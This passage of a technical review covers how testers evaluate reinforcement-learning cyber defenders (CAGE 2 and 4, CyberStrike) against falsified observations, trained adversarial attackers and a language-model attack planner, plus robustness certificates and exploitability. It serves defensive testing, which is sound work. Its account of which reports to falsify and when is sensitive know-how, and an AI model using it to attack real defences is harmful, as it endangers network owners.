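| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | Wait, 0 | Restore, −1 | −1 |
| Adds an alert at step 1 | 1 | Restore, −1 | Wait, 0 | −1 |
| Adds an alert at both steps | 2 | Restore, −1 | Restore, −1 | −2 |
| Hides the alert at step 2 | 1 | Wait, 0 | Wait, −10 | −10 |

An attack designed to change as many decisions as possible would add two false alerts. This would lower the defence's score by only two points, because the first false alert makes the policy remove the intruder. Hiding one alert lowers the score by ten points.

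The formula gives this result when worked backwards with γ = 1. At step 2, the worst outcome is −10 if the intruder is still on the server and −1 if it is gone. At step 1, waiting therefore leads to −10 and restoring to −2, so the attacker lets the policy wait.

CAGE 4 has too many states to work backwards through them all, so a tester can train an attacker instead. When the defender's policy is fixed, choosing the substitute observations is itself an RL problem, in which the attacker's reward is the defender's loss. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) makes the search more efficient with a method called PA-AD. The learned attacker chooses only which way to push the policy's action, and a separate calculation finds a false observation that pushes it that way. In the paper's tests on Atari games and simulated robots, PA-AD did more damage than earlier attacks.

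A policy that ignores its observations can also pass this test, even if it defends poorly. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is best in normal conditions gets no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected. Testers should therefore publish the return under attack together with the normal return.

### Which falsified reports matter most

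*A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2024), from MITRE, presents a method for finding which reports to falsify, and when, to do the most harm. The researchers tested it in CyberStrike, a game they built in which eight red nodes protect one another in a tree. A blue agent with four "hackers" has to discover which nodes protect which, then break into them one by one until it reaches a target. If a hacker attacks a node that still has a protector, the agent can lose that hacker for the rest of the episode. Because the blue agent is an intruder, the study gives no results for a cyber defender, though the method would suit one.

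The agent observes 100 numbers, 64 of which describe which red nodes protect which. Bissey and colleagues trained agents until they won 90% of games, froze them, and collected 10,000 observations with the agents' actions. They then ran the following procedure:

1. Change one number in one observation, to a value that could occur in the game.
2. If the agent's action stays the same, record no effect.
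3. If the action changes, simulate the rest of the episode without further tampering.
4. Compare the end of the episode with the end of the untampered one, for example by how many red nodes survive.

Averaging the differences for each input ranks the inputs by how much harm altering them does, and averaging the differences for each time step shows when an attack does the most harm. For an agent trained with deep Q-learning (DQN), eight of the ten most damaging inputs described the protection network. The most damaging one showed whether node 3 protects node 2. If the attacker hides this link, the agent may attack node 2 too early and lose a hacker.

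Timing mattered as much as the choice of input. Falsifying that entry did the most harm at steps 10 and 15. Falsifying it at either of the first two steps helped the agent, leaving fewer red nodes on average. As in the payroll example, changing the agent's decision can work against the attacker.

An engineer can use such a ranking to decide which reports to protect first, for instance by adding a second sensor for the same information or by moving a count from the machines to a server that is harder to compromise. The ranking is most useful alongside a list of what the attacker can reach. An input that would do great damage if falsified, but comes from a well-protected firewall, may need less work than a less damaging one that any compromised laptop can falsify.

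Bissey and colleagues also describe changes to observations that a competent player would ignore, such as a false report about who protects a node the agent has already captured. If the agent's action changes anyway, the tester has found a fault without needing to know the best action, much as in metamorphic testing of ordinary software.

CyberStrike's ranking covers only one false number at one step. If hiding two alerts together would be disastrous but hiding either alone would be harmless, the ranking would place both near the bottom. Testing every combination would soon take too much computation. Even single changes are numerous in CAGE 4, where the agent in Operational Zone A receives 92 numbers at each of 500 steps, or 46,000 per episode. If changing each number changed the agent's action, simulating the rest of the episode once for each change would take about 11.5 million steps. Bissey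 and colleagues reduced the computation by simulating only a sample.

### Whether an attack transfers to another policy

An attacker who trains a substitute policy relies on attacks developed against it also working on the real one. Bissey and colleagues tested this with five agents. Three used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a close relative of A3C, and two used DQN. The agents also differed in how much an action's chance of success varied during training. The goal of each attack was to make the agent either do nothing or take an action typical of lost games.

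The researchers measured how often a transferred attack changed the action at all, how often it produced exactly the intended action, and how many of the four hackers' individual moves matched the intended ones. Attacks used on the same DQN agent they were designed against produced the intended action 45.8% of the time for one agent and 2.3% for the other, while attacks transferred to the DQN agents never produced it. Attacks on the A2C agents rarely produced the intended action, but transferred attacks did so about as often as attacks designed for the agent itself.

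The zero for DQN is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears, because it counts only attacks that produced one particular action, and any wrong response may be enough for an intruder. The two DQN agents also differed greatly from each other, so neither can represent DQN in general. Although Bissey and colleagues describe the experiment as covering different architectures, the code they print gives the DQN and A2C policies the same layers. The experiment therefore varied the training but not the network structure, so it does not show whether attacks would transfer to a graph-based defender such as King and colleagues'.

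### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

A successful attack proves that the policy can fail within the allowed set. If an attack finds nothing, a better search might still succeed, as with an unsuccessful search for a backdoor. A certificate is a proof that covers every observation in the set, including those nobody has tried.

A certificate usually errs on the safe side, so failing to obtain one does not prove that the policy is vulnerable. The true worst case lies between the two results:

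certified return ≤ worst-case return ≤ return under the strongest attack found

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender normally scores −190, the strongest attack tried brings it down to −400, and the certificate guarantees at least −2,500. The worst case is somewhere between −2,500 and −400. Stronger attacks can lower the upper figure and tighter proofs can raise the lower one, but with a gap this wide the evaluator should report both numbers.

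It is often impractical to prove that a policy will never choose an unsafe action within a region of observations. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the number of steps needed for an exact check of a common type of neural network can grow exponentially in the worst case. The survey also describes methods that need less computation and estimate how likely the policy is to choose an unsafe action within the region. These estimates suit accidental errors better than attacks, because an attacker doesn't pick observations at random.

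### Passing bounds through the network

Interval bound propagation is one way to compute a certificate. The program takes the lowest and highest values the attacker could cause for each input, then calculates lower and upper bounds on the output of each layer in turn. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses this method to bound the Q-value of every action. If the preferred action's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other action, no falsification within the input ranges can change the decision.

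The three-count defender from the earlier worked example has only one layer, so its bounds are easy to find. It had recorded three SSH failures, one file copy and no web requests, and it isolates the machine when its score is above zero. If every count may be wrong by one, the lowest possible score is

0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 − 1.0 = −0.3

and there is no certificate. If the attacker can only add events, and no more than four web requests, the lowest score is 0.1. The decision to isolate is then certified, however many SSH failures and file copies the attacker adds.

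In deeper networks the intervals become too wide because the method does not track how values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. *SafeAdapt* (2026) notes that the method needs only one pass through the network but gives looser bounds as depth increases, and that tighter methods such as CROWN require more computation.

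These bounds apply to one decision at a time. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the total damage for policies that sample their actions:

largest loss of return ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D

R_max is the size of the largest single reward, and D is the most that any allowed falsification can change the probability of any group of actions. With γ at 0.99, the right-hand side is about 19,800 × R_max × D. But two discounted returns cannot differ by more than 200 × R_max anyway, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only if D is below about 1%. Few useful defenders would meet that condition, since an alert is supposed to change what they do.

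### Randomised smoothing

The other main approach adds random noise to the observations on purpose. If the policy still behaves well under the noise, a small deliberate change cannot make much difference, because the noise largely hides it. For a single decision, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, calculate the certified radius as

(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, q₁ and q₂ are the shares of noisy copies for which the policy picks its most common and second most common actions, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The action stays the same if the straight-line distance between the original and altered observations is within this radius. With σ at 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Changing a yes-or-no alert from 1 to 0 is a change of 1, so this certificate would not cover even one hidden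 alert.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the idea to the whole episode. The tester runs the noisy policy many times and estimates the probability p that its return reaches some level C. Under any attack whose changes over the entire episode have a total length of at most τ, the probability of reaching C is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

Suppose the noisy defender reaches an acceptable score in 95% of episodes, again with σ at 0.5. The guaranteed share falls to 36% if the attacker flips one alert in the whole episode, to 12% for two and to about 1% for four. More noise would extend the guarantee to more flipped alerts, but this amount already moves a quiet entry closer to an alert than to no alert 16% of the time. In Zone A, that is about five of the 32 alert entries at every step.

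*CROP* (2021) offers a variant that bounds a percentile of the return instead of its average. This may suit a network owner better, since the average can be good even when a few episodes are disastrous.

### Recent certificates and their cost

The published results come from games and control tasks, where observations are pixels or physical measurements. Sun and colleagues studied smoothed agents, which add random noise to their observations. They found that earlier versions earned much less reward than ordinary agents when not attacked, and were hardly more resistant to attacks. They added a network that removes the noise before a DQN policy uses the observation, and trained PPO policies with the noise present. Under the strongest attacks, their agents earned on average 2.16 times as much reward as earlier smoothed agents.

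In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) changed the training of deep Q-learning agents to directly enlarge the certified radius. They report up to twice the certified return of the methods they compared it with. However, they also report that the certified return still drops rapidly to zero as the allowed change to the observations grows, and that a smoothed agent's guaranteed return is well below what the same agent earns without noise.

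Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises variable returns. They build on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which bounds the average return. The measure is approximately

average return + (β/2) × variance of the return

where a negative β expresses dislike of risk. They trained agents with different values of β to land a spacecraft, balance a pole and decide when to repair a machine. Agents trained to avoid risk usually had better certificates, especially when the attacker could make larger changes. Too much caution made the certificates worse again. In the landing task they improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and declined at −0.8.

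One possible reason comes from the repair task, where a cautious agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a false reading is less likely to change its decision. A cyber defender could get a better certificate the same way, by restoring machines at the slightest suspicion, but its users would lose work as a result.

In the landing task, the certificate can guarantee little more than the worst possible return once the attacker's budget exceeds 0.3, although the budgets ranged up to 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so by Li and colleagues' formula, a budget of 0.3 already allows the true and false observations to have almost entirely different distributions (a distance of 0.997 out of 1). The calculation also assumes that the attacker falsifies only the first observation, but an intruder on a network can start later, for example at step 300.

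### Attacks too weak to find the failure

A defence can look strong because the test attack was badly suited to it. Sun and colleagues showed this with their own smoothed DQN agents. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the observation in whatever direction most reduces the policy's preference for its chosen action, but it doesn't account for the noise that a smoothed agent adds afterwards. Sun and colleagues adapted both PGD and PA-AD to include that noise in the calculation. The attacks could change each value in the observation by at most 0.05. The table gives the agents' average scores.

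| Game | No attack | Standard PGD | Adapted PGD | Standard PA-AD | Adapted PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the three games, standard PGD reduced the reward by an average of 23.6% and adapted PGD by 61.8%. A tester who used only standard PGD on Freeway would have concluded that the agent was almost immune.

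The table also shows why one attack method isn't enough. In Freeway, PA-AD did more damage than PGD when the attacks were standard, but less when they were adapted. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between standard and adapted attacks on their PPO agents, so the value of adapting an attack depends on the defence.

A tester can check that the attack works in three ways. First, the defender's score should collapse as the attack's budget grows, because an attacker who can rewrite every observation can hide the network's real state from almost any policy that relies on observations. If the score stays high, the attack is probably broken. Second, an optimised attack should do clearly more damage than random changes of the same size. Third, if the network is small enough for the tester to calculate the worst case exactly, as in the payroll example, the attack should find that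 worst case.

Another warning sign is when an attack designed with full access to a policy works no better than one designed against a different policy. Bissey and colleagues found this with their A2C agents. The agents may share weaknesses, but the attack may also have made little use of its access, and a better one might have succeeded more often.

### Event counts, graphs and changing networks

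Existing certificates are only partly suited to event counts. Interval bounds can describe an attacker who adds events but can't remove them, as in the three-count example. The bounds also include fractional counts and combinations that no attacker could produce, which makes the guarantee weaker than necessary but still valid. Smoothing certificates treat increases and decreases alike, so part of their guarantee covers decreases that this attacker can't cause. The radius also depends on how the software scales its inputs. Six additional web requests change the raw count by 6, but change the input by only 0.06 if the software divides every count by 100. A supplier should therefore state a certificate in events, such as "any four added web requests", rather than as a bare number.

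The gap is larger for defenders that observe the network as a graph. When an intruder opens a connection between two machines, a graph-based defender receives a new link, which changes which machines' information it combines. A limit on how far each number in a fixed list may move does not cover this kind of change. Li and colleagues, for example, define the state as a fixed-length list of continuous values, and none of the certificates above comes with a test on a graph-based policy.

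CAGE 4 reserves places for 16 machines in each zone, so the observation keeps the same length when the number of hosts changes, up to that limit. A smoothing certificate could therefore in principle average over networks of different sizes if the test episodes include them, but it would hold only for that mixture of networks. Adding a seventeenth machine to a zone would change the shape of the observation and require a new certificate.

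*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) takes an approach that may fit network monitoring better. It calculates how far the observation probabilities can drift before the policy's expected return falls below a chosen threshold. In CAGE 4, a quiet probe raises an alert one time in four, so a tester could calculate how low that rate can go before the defence becomes unacceptable. The answer would be an alert rate, which a security team can measure. The more tractable version of the method requires a policy in the form of a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of internal states, so a tester would first need a good approximation of a neural defender in that form.

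All of these guarantees assume that the attacker changes only what the defender observes, so they don't cover an intruder who misleads it through real actions on the network.

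## Testing against attackers that adapt to the defender

An intruder who cannot falsify any data can still learn how a defender reacts and choose real actions that the defender handles badly. Testers can imitate such an intruder by training an attacker to make that particular defender fail. Researchers call this kind of attacker an adversarial policy.

The tester first freezes the defender so that it stops learning. Finding a good attack is then an ordinary RL problem, as it is with falsified observations, except that the attacker now chooses actions on the network. The attacker can take only the actions that the simulator allows an intruder, such as scanning a machine or trying to break into it. The defender therefore sees only observations that an intruder could cause, so the tester doesn't have to work out separately which ones are reachable.

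In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies for simulated robots in two-player contests. According to *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), these robots seemed to move randomly but often won, because their movements produced observations that the opponent handled badly. An intruder has less freedom than these robots because it has to scan a machine before it can break in.

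### A trained attacker in CAGE 2

Meijer, in a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, tested whether a defender trained against scripted attackers could withstand an attacker that was itself trained. The defender protected the 13 machines of the CAGE 2 challenge, with simulated users active. It trained with PPO for four million steps against the two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. B-line uses prior knowledge of the network's layout to go straight to the critical operational server, while Meander explores every subnet on the way.

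The attacker did not know the defender's weights but could practise against it. At first, the attacker struggled to learn which actions were valid because the defender kept countering them. Meijer therefore trained the attacker for 600,000 steps against a defender that only monitored the network. By the end of this training, the attacker consistently took the server offline within 25 steps, but it could not get beyond the first subnet against the real defender. Meijer then trained it for another two million steps against the real defender, whose weights were frozen.

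Choosing the attacker's reward was also difficult. Earlier work on adversarial policies generally gave the attacker the negative of the defender's reward, but this did not produce a successful attacker here. With some other rewards, the attacker kept breaking into one machine and the defender kept restoring it, so the defender lost points but the attacker got no closer to the server. Meijer finally used a large reward for disrupting the server and smaller ones for progress towards it.

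The table gives the results over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

| Attacker | Defender's average return | Attacker gained privileged access to the server | Defender prevented disruption of the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The trained attacker gained privileged access to the server in almost every episode. When the attacker failed to disrupt the server, it was mainly because the defender restored the server at the last moment. With episodes of 150 steps, the defender prevented disruption only 49.4% of the time.

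Meijer found two new tactics in sample episodes. In the first, the attacker sometimes returned to a user machine and raised its privileges again. The defender responded to that machine, which gave the attacker an extra step on a more valuable enterprise machine. This tactic exploits a habit of this particular defender. The attacker also learned to reach the server from any enterprise machine, which the scripted attackers do not do. This second tactic is a better attack in general and might work against any defender.

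The experiment does not separate the effects of these tactics. Some of the improvement may come from learning to cope with decoys, which the passive defender never used. The experiment also tested only one defender, which performed about as well as the 12th-ranked entry in the original challenge. The study is good evidence that a defender can have near-perfect results against scripted attackers and still have a serious weakness, but it cannot show how common such weaknesses are.

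Two million steps amount to 20,000 full episodes of practice, far more than an intruder would get on a live network. Meijer's threat model assumes the defender is sold as a product, so an attacker could buy a copy and practise in private. The attacker would also need a reasonable simulation of the victim's network.

### Attack strategies from a language model

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, trained a language model to write attack strategies. Their system, Trident, repeats four steps:

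1. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier attack on the defender.
2. A small language model, the planner, reads the summary and generates a strategy for a whole episode.
3. Another language model turns the strategy into a program, with up to three attempts to repair errors.
4. A sandbox runs the program against the frozen defender and calculates a reward.

Only the planner learns. In CAGE 4, the planner's program changes how the standard attacker chooses actions, prioritises machines and processes new observations. The program is not allowed to read hidden information, such as which services are decoys. It can contain conditional rules, but the planner, unlike a human intruder, cannot revise it during an episode.

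For each summary, the planner generates a group of eight strategies. If strategy i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For example, if the group's mean is 20 and its standard deviation is 4, a strategy that earns 26 has an advantage of 1.5. Training then uses PPO's clipped objective, without a critic, to make such strategies more likely. With two summaries per update and 150 updates, the planner tries about 2,400 strategies against each CAGE 4 defender.

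The planner's reward counts events in the attack log, such as gaining full control of a machine or disrupting a service, and subtracts points for failed and invalid actions. Like Meijer's attacker, the planner therefore doesn't directly minimise the defender's return, so other attacks may lower it further.

Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner for each of five defenders. Four of these play CAGE 4:

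- KEEP is King and colleagues' graph-based defender, which Masukawa and colleagues retrained from its published code.
- H-MARL Expert is Singh and colleagues' hierarchical defender, in which a fixed rule chooses between learned sub-policies.
- HMARL4 is another version of the same hierarchical defender.
- MARL is a team of five agents that learn separately from their own observations.

The fifth defender is a single PPO agent in CyberWheel, a simulator whose attacks follow MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

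The researchers also tested each defender against the simulator's standard attacker, against an attacker trained with PPO against that defender, and against the untrained planner. The table gives the defenders' average returns over three runs, with 500 episodes per run for CAGE 4 and 188 for CyberWheel.

| Defender | Standard attacker | PPO attacker | Untrained planner | Trained planner | Reported fall |
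| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −311.11 | −498.74 | −2083.68 | 929.79% |
| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −271.88 | −598.09 | −849.85 | 540.78% |
| HMARL4 | −940.87 | −314.52 | −1701.01 | −2241.72 | 138.26% |
| MARL | −171.09 | −262.13 | −435.84 | −1716.73 | 903.43% |
| CyberWheel PPO | 4574.59 | −66.35 | 2107.84 | 35.70 | 99.22% |

All five defenders did far worse against the trained planner than against the standard attacker, but the share of the drop that comes from training against the defender varies. The untrained planner already caused 465 of the 717 points H-MARL Expert lost, or about 65%, but only 16% of KEEP's loss. Even the untrained planner reads a summary of an earlier attack, so its strategies may already be partly adapted to the defender.

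GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, did less damage in CAGE 4 than the untrained planner. Masukawa and colleagues attribute this to instructions they had refined for the small model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of what stronger current models could do.

In CAGE 4, the PPO attacker was much weaker than the trained planner. HMARL4 scored better against an attacker trained to beat it than against the standard one. KEEP lost 109 points against the PPO attacker and 1,881 against the trained planner, so a tester who used only the PPO attacker might have called KEEP fairly robust. But in CyberWheel the PPO attacker did slightly more damage than the planner, so a tester should try more than one kind of adaptive attacker.

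The CyberWheel result also needs careful interpretation because that defender's return reflects its success with decoys. The trained planner learned to abandon a machine after repeated failures, which helps it avoid decoys. A return near zero may therefore mean mostly that the attacker stopped falling for decoys. A tester would have to count the real servers the attacker disrupted to measure how much harm it did.

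Trident is also hard to move to another simulator, which would need its own instructions, log parsers and rewards. Masukawa and colleagues wrote these by hand for CAGE 4 and CyberWheel.

### What a 628% fall means

Masukawa and colleagues report that Trident degrades the CAGE 4 defenders by 628% on average. For each defender, they divide the points lost by the size of its return against the standard attacker. For H-MARL Expert this is

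(849.85 − 132.63) / 132.63 = 541%

The average of the four CAGE 4 percentages is 628%. CyberWheel is not part of it.

This percentage depends on where the scoring system puts zero. In CAGE 4, a perfect score is zero and defenders lose points from there. If the designers had given each team 1,000 points at the start of an episode, H-MARL Expert's score would have fallen from 867.37 to 150.15, a loss of 83%, with the same events on the network.

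The percentage fall is also larger for defenders that did well beforehand. HMARL4 lost 1,301 points, nearly twice as many as H-MARL Expert, but its reported percentage fall is only about a quarter as large because it started from a poor score. Averaging the four returns before calculating the percentage gives 376% instead of 628%.

Rice and colleagues found that a CAGE 4 team that does nothing scores −6592.68 against the standard attacker. H-MARL Expert normally scores about 6,460 points better than that, and Trident reduced this advantage by 717 points, or 11%. It reduced the retrained KEEP's advantage by 29%. These percentages are approximate because a team that does nothing would probably score differently against Trident's attackers.

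A loss of 717 points can still include many disruptions of important services. A test report should give the returns with and without the attack, along with an outcome that a network owner can interpret, such as the share of episodes in which the attacker disrupts a critical server.

### A hand-written attacker for comparison

Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker called Wrecker by hand. It uses the same actions as the standard CAGE 4 attacker, but it gains control of machines faster, spends less time exploring, and more often returns to machines it already controls to disrupt their services.

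Wrecker lowered KEEP's score from −187.32 to −1115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76, about six times the normal loss in each case. The unpublicised penalty for restorations accounts for less than 7% of either defender's loss under Wrecker.

H-MARL Expert averaged −883.09 over six runs against Wrecker, only slightly worse than the −849.85 it scored against Trident, which had trained against it. Both teams used the published weights, so the comparison is close to like-for-like. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to adapt to H-MARL Expert to do this much damage.

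Against KEEP, Trident did much more damage than Wrecker (−2083.68 versus −1115.65). Trident trained against the defender and may have found weaknesses that Wrecker misses. But Masukawa and colleagues attacked their retrained version of KEEP, while Rice and colleagues attacked the published one, so differences between the two versions could explain part of the gap.

Wrecker is not fully independent of Trident, because Rice and colleagues specified it in the format that Trident's planner uses for its strategies. The format determined which settings they could change, and Trident's developers had already chosen settings that strongly affect an attack. Wrecker therefore shows that someone who knows those settings can write a damaging attack by hand, but finding the settings from scratch might be harder.

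Rice and colleagues also identified where the damage comes from by building milder versions of Wrecker. These versions differ in how strongly the attacker favours machines it already fully controls when it chooses its next target.

| Attacker | KEEP's average score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | −187.32 |
| Wrecker's choice of actions, random choice of machine | −316.62 |
| Wrecker, 4% of the weight on machines it controls | −325.11 |
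| Wrecker, 16% | −539.17 |
| Wrecker, 32% | −773.08 |
| Wrecker, 48% | −928.16 |
| Wrecker, 64% (full version) | −1115.65 |

The new choice of actions accounts for only 129 of the 928 points KEEP loses, and most of the rest comes from the attacker returning to controlled machines. The damage grows steadily as the attacker returns more often. That pattern fits a generally harsher attack better than a trick that works only against KEEP.

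Changing the attacker can make the test easier. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight other scripted attackers from Trident's framework, and it scored better against seven of them than against the standard attacker. A supplier who reports results against "nine different attackers" may therefore have tested the defender mostly against easy ones.

### Separating a harsher attack from a flawed policy

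A lower return under a new attacker can mean that the attack is harder for any defender, or that this policy makes bad decisions that another would avoid. A harder attack may call for better sensors, faster restoration or a network that limits how far an intruder can spread, while retraining or replacing the policy could correct bad decisions.

A tester can start by running the same attack on a reference defender. Let J(π, ρ) be the average return of defender π against attacker ρ, with ρ₀ the standard attacker and ρ₁ the new one. The extra loss of π compared with the reference defender π_ref is

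[J(π, ρ₀) − J(π, ρ₁)] − [J(π_ref, ρ₀) − J(π_ref, ρ₁)]

Wrecker costs KEEP 928 points and H-MARL Expert 706, so with H-MARL Expert as the reference, KEEP's extra loss is 222 points. It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 706 points are unavoidable. Both defenders learned against the same standard attacker, and they may have acquired the same blind spot. The tester therefore also needs references that did not learn from that attacker:

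| Defender that faces the same attack | If it also does badly | If it does well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another learned policy | The attack is harsh, or both policies share a blind spot | The first policy probably has a flaw of its own |
| Fixed rules that use the same alerts | The attack is probably harsh for any defender with these alerts | The learned policy makes poor use of its alerts |
| Fixed rules with full information | Even knowing where the attacker is does not help much | Missing information or poor decisions cause much of the loss |

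Rice and colleagues built a defender with full information about which machines the attacker holds. It restores those machines, each at most once in 30 steps. Their figures imply that it scores about −275 against Wrecker, 841 points better than KEEP. It orders 73.8 restorations per episode and KEEP carries out 74.0, so the gap comes from which machines they restore and when, not how often. This defender is only a reference point, because one that combined restoration with other actions could score higher.

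KEEP lacks the information that the reference defender has, so the 841 points don't measure how flawed KEEP is. In episodes against Wrecker, Rice and colleagues kept a running list of machines with unresolved alerts. When the attacker was on a machine, the list included that machine only 48.0% of the time, and only 27.9% of the list's entries were correct. Even an excellent policy would find many intrusions late with alerts this unreliable.

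In another experiment, Rice and colleagues added a helper with full information to each learned defender. The helper orders an agent to restore a compromised machine, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Wrecker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1115.65 |
| KEEP with helper | −174.8 | −490.8 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −842.76 |
| H-MARL Expert with helper | −133.09 | −427.96 |

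Against the standard attacker, the helper adds 12.5 points to KEEP's score and 3.3 to H-MARL Expert's, and the H-MARL gain is within sampling noise. Against Wrecker, it adds 625 and 415. Both defenders presumably overlook compromised machines in either case, but the standard attacker does little with the machines it holds, so overlooking them loses few points, whereas it loses many against Wrecker. A harsher attack and a weak defence can therefore both be part of the explanation, and the standard CAGE 4 test would not reveal either.

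To test whether Meijer's attacker distracts the defender, a tester could save the simulator's state just before the attacker returns to the user machine, then run the simulation from that point many times, with the attacker returning in half of the runs and waiting in the others. If returning makes the defender leave the enterprise machine alone more often, and the attacker then disrupts the server more often, the defender's response is causing the extra disruption. Running the same comparison on a second defender would show whether the first one is unusual.

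Retraining the defender against the attack is another useful check, because it should reduce a flaw in the policy if the available alerts allow a better response. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker with three random seeds. The average gains were 26, 72 and 109 points, small compared with the 928 points KEEP loses to Wrecker, and for one seed, repeated evaluations gave conflicting results on whether the training had helped. The alerts may not allow a much better response, or KEEP may need longer or different training.

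Even after a defender has been successfully repaired, testers need to search again for attacks that beat it. Meijer reports that Gleave and colleagues found that retraining can protect a policy against one adversarial policy, but that repeating the attack produces another that works. Equilibrium methods try to avoid this cycle by training the defender and attacker against each other.

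## Measuring exploitability with game theory

Testing a defender against a trained attacker can show how much it may lose, but not how much of that loss a better defender would have avoided. Exploitability, a measure from game theory, is the avoidable part. Testers can estimate it with an algorithm that trains attackers and defenders against each other.

### Best response, value and exploitability

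Assume for now that the game is zero-sum, so every point the defender loses is a point the attacker gains. Let u(d, a) be the average return of defender d against attacker a. The defender can be a single policy or a mixture, which picks one of several policies at random at the start of each episode. A best response to d is an attacker that makes u(d, a) as low as possible, and the return it leaves the defender is the worst-case return:

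w(d) = min over a of u(d, a)

The value of the game is the highest worst-case return that any defender can guarantee:

v = max over d of w(d)

The exploitability of d is v − w(d). It is zero for an optimal defender and is never negative. When both sides play optimally, the defender's average return is v, and neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. This is called a Nash equilibrium.

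Suppose, with invented returns, that a tester has two defenders and two attackers, and later finds a third attacker, A3.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 (found later) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | −10 | −100 | −80 |
| D2 | −60 | −30 | −90 |

Before A3 appears, a defender that always uses D1 can lose 100 points, and one that always uses D2 can lose 60. If the defender uses D1 with probability p, its average return is −60 + 50p against A1 and −30 − 70p against A2. Both returns equal −47.5 when p is 0.25. No other mixture guarantees more, so −47.5 is the value of this small game.

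The guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing which policy is running. An attacker who knew it was D1 would choose A2 and take 100 points. A live network also has no episodes, so its operator would have to decide when to draw a new policy.

Against A3, the mixture scores 0.25 × (−80) + 0.75 × (−90) = −87.5, which is 40 points worse than before. The best mixture for the enlarged game uses D1 three quarters of the time and guarantees only −82.5, so the old mixture's exploitability is 5 points. The other 35 points arise because the game is harder than the tester had supposed.

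That split changes again if training produces a third defender, D3, which scores −40, −50 and −60 against the three attackers. D3 alone guarantees −60, and mixing in D1 or D2 would only lower the score against A3. The game's value therefore rises to −60, and the old mixture's exploitability rises from 5 to 27.5, although neither the mixture nor its worst attacker has changed. A tester who has found only poor defenders will therefore mistake avoidable losses for unavoidable ones.

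### The double-oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum published the double-oracle algorithm in 2003. An oracle here is any method that returns a best response. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a few attackers and defenders. Run every pairing in the simulator and enter the average returns in a table.
2. Solve the game in the table, which gives an equilibrium mixture for each side.
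3. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture, and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture.
4. If neither newcomer does better than the mixture on its own side, stop. Otherwise, add both to the table, run the missing pairings and return to step 2.

In the example, once A3 has been discovered, the attackers' mixture uses A2 one eighth of the time and A3 the rest. D1 and D2 each score −82.5 against this mixture and D3 scores −58.75, so D3 is added to the table.

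Because the old policies stay in the table, a new defender can't lose the ability to beat an old attacker without the loss showing up there. Such a loss can go unnoticed when a developer retrains one policy against only the latest attack. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) notes that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium of the full game if both sides have a finite number of possible policies. The best responses must also be exact. With neural policies, researchers use RL as the oracle, which gives only approximate best responses. This variant is called policy-space response oracles. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) used it to decide which security alerts to investigate first, and *PoolFlip* (2025) applied it to an abstract game in which two sides compete for control of a resource.

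### Results on CAGE 2 and CAGE 4

*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby et al., 2025) applies the algorithm to both CAGE challenges. BAE Systems and partners did the work with funding from the UK's defence research laboratory. Their version, multiple response oracles, uses different methods to train several new policies for a side in each round and adds them all to the table. A tester can use it to compare and combine published defenders.

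On CAGE 2, Palmer and colleagues trained defenders with two methods: the PPO method Cardiff University used to win the challenge, without its routine for recognising the two standard attackers, and the graph-based PPO method behind KEEP. The attacker's reward was the negative of the defender's. Meijer had tried the same reward without success, but Palmer and colleagues also blocked invalid actions during the attacker's training, which may be why their attacker learned.

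To speed up training, they added a shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = τ(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

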